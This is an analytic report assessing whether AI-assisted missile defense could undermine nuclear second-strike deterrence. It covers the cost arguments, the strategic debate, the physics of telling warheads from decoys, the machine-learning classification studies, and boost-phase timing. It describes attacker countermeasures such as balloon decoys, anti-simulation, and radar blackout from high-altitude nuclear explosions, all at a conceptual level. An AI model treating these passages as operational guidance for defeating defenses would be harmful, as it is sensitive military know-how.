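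A lead would help during the contest as well as before it. When the rival found a way to fool the defense, the leading country's AI could design a fix before the rival found another. Pimpale relies heavily on this claim because he accepts that past defensive programs prompted rivals to add warheads and devices to help those warheads get through.

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors argue more broadly that powerful AI may automate AI research itself and so give the first country to possess it an expanding lead in both offensive and defensive power. A sudden advance in missile defense would be one possible result, perhaps using a method nobody has thought of yet. Because they don't specify a design, this version of the argument is hard to test, and showing that every known design is too expensive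 does not refute it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect rivals to threaten sabotage before accepting such a loss of power, so a country might never get to use its lead.

Pimpale's more specific version has a gap in its arithmetic. His article forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would bring its price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile. A rich defender could accept a ratio of 1, but the cost advantage would not have shifted to the defender. A hundredfold cut would require AI to eliminate 99% of the cost, leaving 1% for everything AI cannot make cheaper, including metal, propellant, optics and assembly workers' wages. His estimate for the ground-based interceptor is between the two, at about 23-fold.

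His claim is also weaker than the word "reversal" suggests. In the longer assessment, he calls it implausible that even an AI-assisted defense could stop an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal, but he expects it to work against whatever survives a first strike.

### How fast AI research is moving

Pimpale's forecast requires AI that can do days of engineering work with little help. In the longer assessment, written in 2026, he cited figures from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, showing that the models then available could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour, with 80% reliability. He noted that the length of these tasks had been growing exponentially. If the trend held, he expected AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own by the early 2030s.

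Pimpale expects other kinds of engineering to follow software, because AI has improved at roughly the same rate across many fields. He also points to OpenAI's discoveries in mathematics and physics, and to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has helped researchers look for new drugs.

These results make it hard to argue that AI cannot do original research. But success in software and mathematics is weaker evidence about interceptors, because a computer can often check answers in those fields quickly. A kill vehicle can't be checked that way, because a simulation helps only as far as it matches the real target, and the rest requires flight tests. Pimpale expects a similar limit, with projects waiting for people to run experiments as AI improves. He also thinks current models are poor at physical reasoning because they lack training data, which companies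 would pay to collect if the skill became valuable.

### The case that attackers keep the advantage

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. Their *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which first appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, examines three ways to take away a rival's second strike. A country could destroy the rival's weapons, cut the links that carry its launch orders, or intercept its missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani developed the argument in a long interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, released in March 2026.

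They concede that AI could do a good deal for missile defense. Better software could predict a missile's path more easily and help commanders decide faster after a launch. Machine learning could combine readings from many sensors to separate warheads from decoys. Advances in materials could produce lighter interceptors that cost less and maneuver better. These improvements cover much of what Pimpale wants from AI, so the two sides disagree mainly about what the rival does in the meantime.

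A rival would have plenty of time to respond to missile defenses, because they take years to build and the construction is easy to see. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on how quickly a country turns AI progress into a military advantage and how quickly its rivals adapt. If the country moves faster than a rival can adapt, the rival is vulnerable for a time. AI that analyzes intelligence a country already collects could create this vulnerability unnoticed, since it need not change anything a rival can observe, whereas thousands of new interceptors would be very hard to miss. By this reasoning, missile defense is one of the less likely routes to a sudden advantage.

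The rival may not need advanced AI to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's clearest examples concern mobile launchers, which a country can protect by hanging nets over roads, building dummy vehicles or driving faster. It can counter missile defense by firing from unexpected directions, launching many missiles and decoys together, or attacking the radars and interceptors. It can also hide or falsify the data used to train the defender's algorithms. If these measures are cheap enough, the gap in Pimpale's scenario matters less, because the rival can afford them without using AI to lower their cost.

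History mostly supports this view. Each side in the Cold War answered the other's improvements, as when the Soviet Union responded to American missile defense with more warheads. But Winter-Levy also points out that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for stretches between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, and that the Soviets were slow to adapt. This advantage never came close to letting the United States destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once, but it shows that a major power can leave a serious weakness unfixed for years, even when its survival may depend on fixing it.

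Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, an American research organization, thinks AI may work as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than detection, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. If so, more intelligence would not always favor the side trying to find things. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report Geist worked on, advises American forces to look for uses of AI that exploit mass and deception, among other things. An attacker needs both to get through a missile defense, so if the advice is sound for the United States, it should also be sound for countries that aim missiles at it.

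RAND has also studied limits that would bind even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, which builds on that work, traces such limits to computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. Each could limit missile defense. The number of ways to assign interceptors to objects grows explosively with the size of the attack, so a computer may find a good plan but not the best one. If a decoy and a warhead produce the same readings, no analysis of those readings can tell them apart. And a factory needs time to make a rocket however quickly someone designs it. Geist has suggested that some problems in disarming a nuclear rival may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could solve them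 in a useful time. Winter-Levy mentioned this argument to 80,000 Hours but was unsure about going that far.

The intractability argument is the weakest of these points. A problem that is intractable in general can still have good approximate solutions in the cases that matter, and a defender needs only a plan that stops enough warheads, not the best possible one. The limit on information is a much stronger argument, but it applies only if the attacker can make the readings match, which is an engineering question.

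In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib note that nuclear bombs and the missiles that deliver them can run on technology from the 1950s or earlier. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and a submarine deep in the ocean is hard to hear no matter how intelligent the listener is. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to imagine an AI so powerful that no task is too difficult for it. They conclude that they do not know whether AI will defeat nuclear deterrence.

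They do expect threatened countries to take extreme measures. A government might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps canceling it. A weaker country could even threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping the climate damage would reach its enemy. Interceptors couldn't prevent this, since there would be no missiles to shoot down. But an opponent might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would also destroy the country that made it.

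Winter-Levy and Lalwani also acknowledge that their case is weakest in a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. A rival might then have no time to respond. Even so, they expect armed forces to need time to test new systems, change their plans and persuade leaders to trust the result. Lalwani says governments should take this scenario seriously even if they think it unlikely.

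### When a partial defense is enough

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts most of these objections. It says a complete defense would be impossibly expensive and slow to build, and useless against bombs delivered by other means. But it adds that a defense may only have to "mop up" the missiles that its owner's first strike misses.

Pimpale gives missile defense the same role. Efforts to find submarines, track mobile launchers and hit silos will each miss some weapons, and the defense has to intercept all the warheads those weapons launch. A more effective strike leaves fewer to intercept. He thinks a defense could plausibly intercept a few dozen surviving warheads, given enough AI-assisted research and three to five years of construction.

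In the earlier example, a rival with 300 single-warhead missiles loses 90% of them to a first strike and has 30 left. If failures are independent, the defense has a 95% chance of stopping every warhead only if each one's chance of getting through is at most about 0.05 divided by the number of warheads. The table applies this rule to several illustrative cases.

| What the rival can still launch | Warheads facing the defense | Share it must stop for a 95% chance that none gets through | Average number that get through if it stops 90% |
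|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 missiles, one warhead each | 300 | 99.98% | 30 |
| 30 missiles, one warhead each | 30 | 99.8% | 3 |
| 30 missiles, eight warheads each | 240 | 99.98% | 24 |
| A small arsenal of 10 missiles, one warhead each | 10 | 99.5% | 1 |

Destroying 90% of the missiles on the ground lets the defense miss ten times as large a share of the remaining warheads with the same assurance. But it still has to stop 99.8% of them, and adding interceptors cannot achieve that if even a few warheads in a thousand get through because of failures that make every shot at them miss.

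Much also depends on which missiles survive. Pimpale estimates that a missile submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each. If the 30 surviving missiles are aboard two submarines, the defense may face 240 warheads, nearly as many as if all 300 single-warhead missiles had survived. Pimpale still thinks it highly likely that cheap ground-based interceptors could handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads. That is far more than the few dozen in his overall assessment. The higher figure depends mainly on having many kill vehicles to fire at each warhead, which would not help if they failed for the same reason.

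Another difficulty, which Pimpale partly acknowledges, is that building the missile defense needed to make a first strike safe would reveal the plan. A first strike works best as a surprise, while most submarines are in port and most mobile launchers are in their garrisons. Nobody can hide large fields of interceptors or 100,000 satellites during years of construction, and a worried rival could respond by sending its submarines to sea and dispersing its launchers. Pimpale therefore thinks the defense suits a country that builds openly and uses its superiority to make threats. The defense would then have to work against a rival that is already on alert.

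A defense might matter against a small nuclear power even without a first strike. Stopping all of 10 warheads is still hard, as the bottom row shows, but it takes far fewer interceptors than stopping 300, and a small country has less money to add more warheads. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* rates small nuclear powers as much easier to disarm or outlast than Russia or China. It says the United States could "probably not" undermine China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to strengthen its forces. Each doubt about whether a first strike would succeed would give China time to create new doubts.

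Russia falls between these cases because it has a large and varied arsenal but, according to the essay, almost no capacity to compete in AI. The essay predicts that Russia's economy will keep falling behind until the state becomes vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union did. Missile defense would then hardly matter. But if Pimpale is right that costs will fall only for the country ahead in AI, his cost argument is more plausible for Russia than for any other large nuclear power.

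### How much damage would still deter an attack

The value of a defense that lets three of 30 warheads through depends on an old dispute about nuclear strategy. One school relies on mutual assured destruction, the standoff that second-strike forces create. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic specialists favor this view. They argue that unless a country can be highly confident of destroying all of an enemy's weapons, the number it destroys makes little difference. If 10% of Russia's or China's weapons reached the United States, the result would still be catastrophic.

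The other school, damage limitation, holds that a country should threaten its rival's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they could do. Winter-Levy said that this has long been US policy, although it has less support among academics. Its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also think that if a rival believes the United States could limit its own losses, it may take American threats to escalate more seriously and give way sooner in bargaining. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, found the basic point persuasive because an attack with 300 weapons is very different from one with five.

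In the example with 30 surviving missiles, a defense that stops 90% of warheads reduces the average number of explosions from 30 to three. If each warhead would have destroyed a different city, the defense saves an average of 27 cities, which a believer in damage limitation would count as a great success. But there is still a 96% chance that at least one warhead gets through, and a believer in mutual assured destruction would conclude that no sane leader would start a war on those terms.

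Both can be right because they concern different decisions. A leader at peace who is considering an attack compares losing three cities with losing none. A leader convinced that the rival is about to launch compares losing three with losing about 30, since the same defense would let through about 30 of the 300 warheads in a full attack. A partial defense therefore does little to make an unprovoked attack attractive. But in a crisis, when each side already fears the other, it could make striking first more tempting by reducing the expected loss to a level some leaders might accept.

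Leaders would also have to trust a system that nobody could rehearse using. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Even a president who believed this might not risk the country by acting on it. Winter-Levy added that the United States did not use its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons to attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public would not accept it.

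Rivals may act before anyone knows whether the defense would work, and their expected response depends little on the answer. Pimpale expects countries that fear for their deterrent to build more weapons, shorten the time they allow for decisions, and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the fear is probably exaggerated, but they predict much the same behavior and worry about accidental launches.

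### Where the views part

How much damage a country would accept is a political question that research cannot settle. The other disagreements concern facts that evidence can test.

- Discrimination: Pimpale hopes that laser pulses could nudge light decoys off course while leaving heavy warheads almost unmoved, so that interceptors would be fired only at real targets. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that software can learn to recognize decoys that rivals take care to conceal.
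- Reach: Because most interceptors in orbit are out of position at any moment, Pimpale assumes that if it takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, it would take 100,000 to stop ten fired from the same place.
- Cost: A reversal requires AI to make interceptors cheaper much faster than it makes missiles, warheads and decoys cheaper. The attacker's side may have less room for savings if its methods are already cheap, but it also needs less.
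- Time: Pimpale allows three to five years for construction. His opponents think a rival could use those years to add warheads or change its missiles, and that factories and flight tests will move more slowly than research.
- Ways round: A country that cannot get through a missile defense may attack its satellites and radars, or deliver nuclear weapons by sea or by smuggling. Those who favor a partial defense have to assume that a first strike would remove most of these options as well.

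## Whether better sensing and AI could tell warheads from decoys

The dispute between Pimpale and his critics over discrimination matters because a defender who cannot pick out the warhead must either fire at everything that resembles one or risk letting it through. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) concluded that "no practical missile defense system can avoid the need for midcourse discrimination", and called discrimination the most formidable challenge in midcourse defense. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes an official report that calls the effect of shooting at junk or decoys "dramatic and devastating". Hitting a missile before it releases any decoys would avoid the problem, but the defense would still face it with every missile that got past.

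AI could help tell warheads from decoys by extracting more information from existing sensors' measurements or by helping engineers invent sensors that measure something new. Better software is much quicker to introduce than a new radar or satellite, but it can only use the information that the sensors collect.

### Why a balloon keeps pace with a warhead

With almost no air to slow the balloon, a one-kilogram balloon and a warhead of several hundred kilograms that leave a missile at the same velocity follow the same path, because acceleration due to gravity does not depend on an object's mass. Gravity pulls harder on the warhead, but the warhead also needs proportionally more force to change its motion. The force on an object of mass *m* at distance *r* from the center of the Earth is *GMm*/*r*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the Earth's mass. Dividing by *m* gives the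 acceleration, *GM*/*r*².

A warhead and its decoys drift apart because each leaves the missile at a slightly different velocity. If a spring pushes a decoy away at 1 m/s, the decoy will be roughly 1.5 km from the warhead after 25 minutes. A radar can measure this drift, but the drift depends on how the attacker chooses to release each object.

In a 2026 paper, also called *Space-based Missile Defense*, David Wright of MIT writes that midcourse countermeasures remain an unsolved problem despite decades of work. He adds that putting the interceptors in orbit does not solve it, because they would face the same cloud of objects.

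### What the sensors measure

A warhead differs from a balloon mainly on the inside, in its mass and its nuclear material. Radars and telescopes measure the outside.

A radar sends out pulses and measures their echoes, whose strength depends on the object's size, shape, material and orientation. A radar that uses a wide band of frequencies can also measure how the echo is spread along the line of sight, which gives a crude one-dimensional outline of the object called a high-resolution range profile. With a bandwidth of 1 GHz, the radar can separate features about 15 cm apart, so it divides a meter-long warhead into six or seven slices. If the object spins or wobbles, parts of it move toward and away from the radar, which slightly shifts the frequency of the echo. *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* uses these shifts, on the assumption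 that warheads spin steadily while decoys and debris tumble.

An infrared sensor measures the heat an object gives off, which depends on the object's temperature, area and surface. One brightness reading cannot distinguish a small warm object from a larger, cooler one, but readings at two wavelengths help separate temperature from size. Changes over time also help, because a thin balloon warms in sunlight and cools in shadow faster than a warhead does.

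The kill vehicle's infrared telescope is about 20 cm across, according to Wright. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers, a telescope that wide blurs a one-meter object into a point until the object is about 16 km away, which is 1.6 seconds before the collision at a closing speed of 10 km/s. Until then, the kill vehicle's computer has to tell warheads from decoys by their brightness, their color and how these change. Software can sharpen a blurred image a little, but it cannot restore detail that the telescope never collected.

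Visible-light sensors measure reflected sunlight, so they work only when the object is in the sun. *Machine learning-based classification for Single Photon Space Debris Light Curves* (Trummer, Reza and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to classify space debris by its changing brightness, which contains information about its shape, orientation and rotation. The brightness of a warhead or decoy would contain the same kinds of information, but the attacker can design the object's shape, orientation and rotation.

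### How an attacker can confuse the sensors

The missile's own debris causes some of the confusion. According to the American Physical Society, this debris includes insulation and bits of unburned fuel. In fly-by tests in 1997 and 1998, the American kill vehicle could not distinguish some of the objects it observed from the mock warhead, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019).

An attacker can add decoys that imitate the warhead. Aluminum-coated plastic balloons can look the same as the warhead to radar and to infrared and visible-light sensors, and they weigh so little that one missile can carry many of them. The attacker can also release chaff to clutter the radar picture, or break up the missile's last stage so that the pieces return radar echoes like a warhead's.

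Anti-simulation reverses the method by disguising the warhead as a decoy. The simplest version puts the warhead inside a balloon and releases it among empty ones. The attacker does not have to make decoys that look like a bare warhead, since the defender never observes one. The balloons can also vary in shape, coating and motion, which leaves the defender with no way of knowing which differences indicate the warhead. A large enough balloon also makes the warhead inside hard to hit, even for a kill vehicle that has chosen the right balloon.

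According to the American Physical Society, the present American missile defense system does not appear to have sensors that could distinguish a warhead from credible decoys or reliably confirm that a warhead has been destroyed. The society expects American capabilities to stay low for the next 15 years, even against North Korea.

### The limit set by overlapping signatures

Suppose a computer combines all the measurements of an object into a single score, and warheads usually score higher than decoys. Both vary, so some scores could come from either. If a score is equally likely to come from a warhead or a decoy, further analysis of that score can't identify the object any better than a coin toss.

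In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best rule for such cases. The defender should compare how likely each reading would be from a warhead with how likely it would be from a decoy, and engage the object when the ratio is high enough. For any given chance of engaging the warhead, no other rule wastes fewer shots on decoys. The data therefore set the lowest possible error rate, however intelligent the analyst is.

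The following hypothetical example was created for this report and is not an estimate for any real system. A missile releases one warhead and 20 decoys. The scores of both kinds of object follow bell curves (normal distributions) with the same standard deviation (a measure of spread). The defender wants a 99% chance of engaging the warhead, so it sets the cutoff at a score that 99% of warheads would exceed. It fires four interceptors at every object that scores above the cutoff.

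If the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the share of decoys above the cutoff is Φ(2.33 − *d*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *x* standard deviations above its average. The defense fires an average of 4 × [0.99 + 20 × Φ(2.33 − *d*)] interceptors.

| Separation between warhead and decoy scores | Share of decoys engaged | Average number of interceptors fired |
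|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 83 |
| 1 standard deviation | 91% | 77 |
| 2 standard deviations | 63% | 54 |
| 3 standard deviations | 25% | 24 |
| 4 standard deviations | 5% | 8 |

A separation of one standard deviation between warheads and decoys would be easy to detect in a laboratory with many samples, but it would save only about six interceptors. A separation of three standard deviations would save about 59, though stopping this one missile would still take more than half of the 44 interceptors the United States has. Stopping ten such missiles would take about 240.

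The table assumes the best possible rule, so AI could not improve on any row. If the present software does worse than that rule, AI could improve it to match. AI could also combine measurements that people have not thought to combine. Nine independent measurements, each with a separation of one standard deviation, together give a separation of √9, or three, standard deviations. If the data already contained all nine, combining them would cut the number of interceptors from 77 to 24 without any new sensor.

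The gain from additional measurements depends on why the scores vary. Longer tracking or better processing will help average out random sensor noise, but if the scores vary because the objects themselves differ, measuring the same balloon again gives the same misleading reading. Measurements also aren't independent if one coating changes several of them together.

An attacker can exploit this through anti-simulation. Suppose the average warhead and the average decoy score three standard deviations apart, and the attacker varies the warhead's disguise enough to double the spread of its possible scores without changing their average. To keep a 99% chance of engaging the warhead, the defender must then accept objects with a much wider range of scores. Even under the best possible rule, the number of interceptors needed rises from 24 to about 77.

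### What machine learning has achieved on simulated targets

Published studies report high accuracy, but mostly on targets the researchers simulated themselves. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) modeled five radars observing warheads, heavy decoys, light decoys and debris. Its method gave more weight to whichever radar seemed most reliable at the time. The best way of combining the radars' results averaged about 97% accuracy across nine classification methods, compared with 64% to 93% for a single radar.

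The gain from combining radars is plausible, but the test was easy. The warheads wobbled by 5 or 8 degrees, the heavy decoys by 10 or 12 and the light decoys by 15 or 20, while the debris tumbled, so the researchers had built in a difference for the software to find. The test used only eight objects, all on one flight path. Wei and colleagues also cut each radar recording into windows of 2 to 10 seconds that started one second apart, then divided the windows at random between training and testing. Many test windows therefore overlapped windows the software had trained on. The result shows that the software could recognize the same eight objects again, which is much easier than recognizing a new one.

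Infrared recognition of warheads can become much less accurate as conditions get worse. In *A Multi-Dimensional Feature Fusion Recognition Method for Space Infrared Dim Targets*, Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2024) simulated a warhead, three kinds of decoy and debris in five scenes with increasing errors. Their method recognized the warhead 97.5% of the time in the easiest scene and 62.5% in the hardest. A comparison neural network fell from 92% to 28.5%.

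Wilkening calculates that the defense needs 97.8% reliability for an 80% chance of stopping ten warheads, so even 97.5% falls just short. At 62.5%, the chance of recognizing all ten would be less than 1%, however many interceptors the defense had.

Researchers at the Changchun Institute of Optics and other Chinese institutions write in *Res-LK-SLR* (2024) that most work in the field uses idealized data and performs worse in practice. They tried to make their own simulation more realistic by adding clouds, detector noise and small motions of the target. Because real recordings are rare, they trained their network on only 100 objects. It classified 32 of 35 test objects correctly (91%), while the other methods they tried scored 63% to 74%. But the objects belonged to 14 unnamed classes, so the overall figure does not measure how well the network would pick out a warhead.

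Newer AI may need fewer examples. *Large Language Models Can Achieve* (2025) converted radar profiles into text and used general-purpose language models to classify them from only a few labeled examples, with no further training. This could help against a new type of missile that the defender has observed once or twice. But the profiles were again simulated. So were the radar echoes in *L1-Constrained Fractional-Order Gradient Descent for Axial Dimension Estimation of Conical Targets*, a 2025 study that estimates the length of cone-shaped objects.

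These studies are good evidence that software can find differences between objects when the differences exist, and more capable AI will probably find fainter ones. But the researchers decided how the targets would look in each study, so the results are weak evidence about real attacks. Military laboratories presumably have better data from their own flight tests, but those tests use American mock warheads and decoys based on American guesses about foreign ones.

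### Learning from an opponent's data

A missile defender cannot count on more data to solve the problem of unfamiliar cases, though it eventually does in most uses of machine learning. The defender can observe foreign missile tests, but there are few of them, and the opponent decides what to fly. The opponent can test one set of decoys in peacetime and keep another for war. It can also let the defender record a warhead with one coating and wobble, then change both.

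In the numerical example, suppose the defender has used peacetime test data to set its cutoff for a separation of three standard deviations. In the real attack, the warhead has a new coating and scores like an average decoy. The defense would then engage the warhead only 25% of the time. The operators would see nothing wrong, because about the usual number of objects would score above the cutoff.

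An AI system could guard against this by training on millions of invented disguises, or by flagging any object unlike those it had trained on. But a cautious defender has to fire at unfamiliar objects, so the attacker can use up interceptors by making its decoys unlike anything the system has seen. The attacker can also jam the radar or send back false echoes. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) still treats such electronic countermeasures as a problem for classifiers that use radar profiles.

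People can challenge the defender's assumptions too. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010) describes a group of outside scientists, later called the Black Team, whose work led the Missile Defense Agency to abandon some long-held assumptions about discrimination in 2006. The agency accepted the findings but struggled to act on them because it had already bought expensive hardware and signed contracts for the old approach. JASON recommended that an independent body design countermeasures, simulate how they would perform and, where justified, build them for flight tests. AI could make the design and simulation much faster. It could also help the agency act on the findings sooner where new software was enough, but not where the radars were measuring the wrong things.

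### Probing the objects

A defender could also act on the objects and observe how they respond. This could lower the error floor by producing information that passive sensors do not collect.

Pimpale proposes laser pulses that would vaporize a little of each object's surface, and the escaping vapor would push the object the other way. A push that changes the speed of a one-kilogram decoy by 1 m/s would change the speed of a 300-kilogram warhead by about 3 mm/s. After 100 seconds, the decoy would be 100 m off its path and the warhead about 30 cm. The method might also expose a warhead inside a balloon, because the balloon could not move far without taking the warhead along.

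The attacker could respond with heavier decoys, but each missile could then carry fewer of them. A missile with 100 kg to spare can carry 100 decoys of 1 kg but only two of 50 kg. JASON thought a main aim of missile defense should be to make countermeasures difficult, costly and uncertain. A working laser of this kind would do that without having to identify every object perfectly.

Delivering enough laser energy to a meter-wide object hundreds of kilometers away is difficult, and the laser has to do this for every object in the cloud. It also has to be within range of the flight path. The United States had a program to put lasers on drones to track objects and tell them apart, though the American Physical Society does not describe it as using the lasers to push objects. The society judged that such a system would be complex to operate, and the Pentagon requested no money for it in the 2022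 budget. AI could help design lighter lasers and steadier pointing systems, so this is one of the better opportunities for research to help tell warheads from decoys.

Particle beams could help tell warheads from decoys, because fast particles should produce more neutrons and gamma rays when they strike a thick, heavy warhead than when they pass through a thin balloon. The accelerator would have to be in space because air absorbs the beam, and the beam would have to consist of neutral atoms because the Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of charged ones. The returning signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector ten times farther away receives a hundredth as much. Such a beam would need less power than one meant to destroy the warhead, but building and maintaining accelerators in orbit would still be a large undertaking.

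The defender could instead send small spacecraft to inspect the objects up close. A spacecraft flying straight through a cloud of objects 10 km wide, at a closing speed of 10 km/s, would cross it in one second. A 20 cm visible-light telescope could begin to show the outline of a one-meter object about 33 seconds before arrival, compared with 1.6 seconds for an infrared telescope of the same size. But if the warhead were inside a balloon, the telescope would show the balloon's outline. A spacecraft that traveled alongside the objects would have longer to study them, but it would need a powerful rocket to match their speed and would have to reach them within minutes.

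Another way to test the objects is to hit them. The Next Generation Interceptor, now in development, will carry several kill vehicles, and the flash from each collision might show whether the object was heavy. The United States has put 22 small sensor packages on commercial satellites to detect such flashes. The American Physical Society thinks these sensors might distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed balloon, but is less sure that they could distinguish a warhead from a piece of the rocket. This approach would also require enough kill vehicles to hit most of the objects and enough time to fire again.

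### Blinding the sensors with a nuclear explosion

An attacker could also blind the defender's radars with high-altitude nuclear explosions, as Garwin and Bethe described in 1968. These explosions leave ionized gas that absorbs and bends radar signals. In an example from the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at 400 km would create an ionized region more than 400 km across. Within 15 minutes, the region would extend from below 300 km to nearly 1,000 km in altitude, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

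North Korea's largest nuclear test had an estimated yield of 140 to 250 kilotons, well below a megaton, but a weaker effect might be enough to disrupt radar. In 1963 the Defense Department studied ionized regions much smaller and 10 to 100 times less dense than those expected from a nuclear explosion. Radars of the type now used for early warning made average tracking errors of 4 km, and the apparent size of the target varied by a factor of 10,000. A classifier that relied on echo strength would be useless in those conditions.

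Higher-frequency radars would do better, because absorption falls with the square of the frequency. Absorption at 10 GHz is a hundredth of that at 1 GHz. Radars designed for discrimination use higher frequencies than early-warning radars, so they might be able to track the objects for part of the flight, but fluctuating echoes would still make the warhead harder to identify. The infrared glow from such an explosion might also hide the objects from the kill vehicle's sensor, but scientists know less about this glow.

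The attacker would have to use up a warhead to disrupt radar with a nuclear explosion, though it might not need to plan for this. A warhead can have a fuse that sets it off as an interceptor approaches, or it might explode when hit, so an interception could blind the defender's radars to the warheads that followed. AI could correct some of the errors caused by bent radar signals and combine readings from sensors with a clearer view, but it could not recover echoes that the ionized gas had absorbed. Real data on these effects would also be scarce, because a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space.

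### How hard good decoys are to make

Defense officials have long replied that critics make countermeasures sound too easy. In 2003 the Pentagon contended that near-term adversaries were unlikely to be able to build effective decoys, as Boese reported in *Study Casts Doubt on Boost-Phase Missile Defense*. This argument has some merit, because a convincing decoy has to survive launch, inflate properly and match the warhead in radar, infrared and visible light at once, from several directions, for 20 minutes or more. Its designers do not know exactly which measurements the defender uses, and testing it in flight gives the defender data about it.

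JASON, which had access to classified information, found in 2010 that much remained to be learned about how practical and effective countermeasures would be. North Korea's record also gives some reason to doubt how practical they are. In June 2024 it announced a test of a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video indicated that the test had probably failed. As of the American Physical Society's 2025 study, North Korea had not demonstrated countermeasures on a long-range missile.

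The National Research Council's committee criticized the existing defense but thought available technology could help interceptors single out their targets, according to Physics Today's *Experts say improvements are needed in US missile defense system* (2012). It proposed using high-frequency radars and infrared sensors together to watch the same objects for a long time. The Missile Defense Agency chose to rely on a lower-frequency radar in Alaska instead. The defense is therefore poor at telling warheads from decoys today partly because of decisions about what to build, and AI might achieve more with the sensors the committee wanted than with the ones the agency has.

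The Pentagon's reply is much weaker against anti-simulation, because a balloon that hides a warhead does not have to imitate one. The American Physical Society thinks a country might be able to test such balloons adequately, and unobserved, in ground facilities. US intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that countries such as North Korea would probably have simple countermeasures by the time they flight-tested long-range missiles. The agencies also judged that Russia and China had been developing countermeasures for decades and would probably be willing to sell the technology.

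JASON concluded that, given reasonable time, money and expertise, an attacker can in principle field countermeasures that the defender cannot handle at any reasonable extra cost. AI-designed sensors might change that, particularly if they could measure mass. But AI can also help the attacker, because a decoy designer can use the same simulations that produce artificial radar echoes for training a classifier to check how closely a balloon matches a warhead.

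## Whether a missile can be stopped while its engines burn

A defense that hits a missile while its engines are burning does not have to tell warheads from decoys, because the missile is still carrying them all. The missile is also more fragile than a warhead and much easier to see. One hit can stop several warheads and protect every city within the missile's range. These advantages drew the Strategic Defense Initiative to the boost phase in the 1980s, and Trump's 2025 order calls for interceptors in orbit for the same reasons. Scoles reported in *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (2026) that no such system was operational as of August 2026.

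A rising missile is easy to destroy up close. The National Research Council pointed out in 2012 that a soldier with a heavy machine gun 300 yards from the launch pad could do it, since the missile would be visible and moving slowly. A real interceptor has to start hundreds of kilometers away and arrive within a few minutes, by which time the missile is traveling about as fast as the interceptor.

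### Where the seconds go

Most estimates of what it takes to stop a missile while its engines burn go back to a study that the American Physical Society released in 2003. That study, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), modeled missiles, sensors and interceptors second by second. In 2025 the society applied the same method to two missiles that North Korea had tested since the first study. The table gives the timings in seconds after launch.

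| Event | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 45 | 30 |
| Defense knows enough to fire | 65 | 45 |
| Last useful moment to hit | 285 | 165 |
| Engines stop | 289 | 170 |
| **Time left for the interceptor to fly** | **220** | **120** |

Part of the delay before firing comes from waiting for the missile to become visible and reveal its speed and heading, not from slow computers. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) explain in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* that the best infrared satellites cannot see a rocket through dense cloud, which at middle latitudes rarely rises above 7 km. Once the missile clears the cloud, it appears as a bright spot that might also be a jet aircraft or a large fire. Its high horizontal speed distinguishes it from these, but a missile climbs almost straight up at first and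 needs time to build up that speed. The defender also has to learn roughly where the missile is heading, because the paths from North Korea to the 48 contiguous states span about 40 degrees.

The deadline comes slightly before the engines stop because the warhead keeps whatever speed it has when the missile is hit. A missile stopped a few seconds early drops its warhead short of the target. The table's deadlines of 285 and 165 seconds are later than they would be if the defense covered the whole country, since they leave out Alaska and the northern parts of the country. Protecting northern cities would mean hitting either missile 10 seconds earlier, and protecting Alaska would mean hitting it another 10 to 15 seconds before that.

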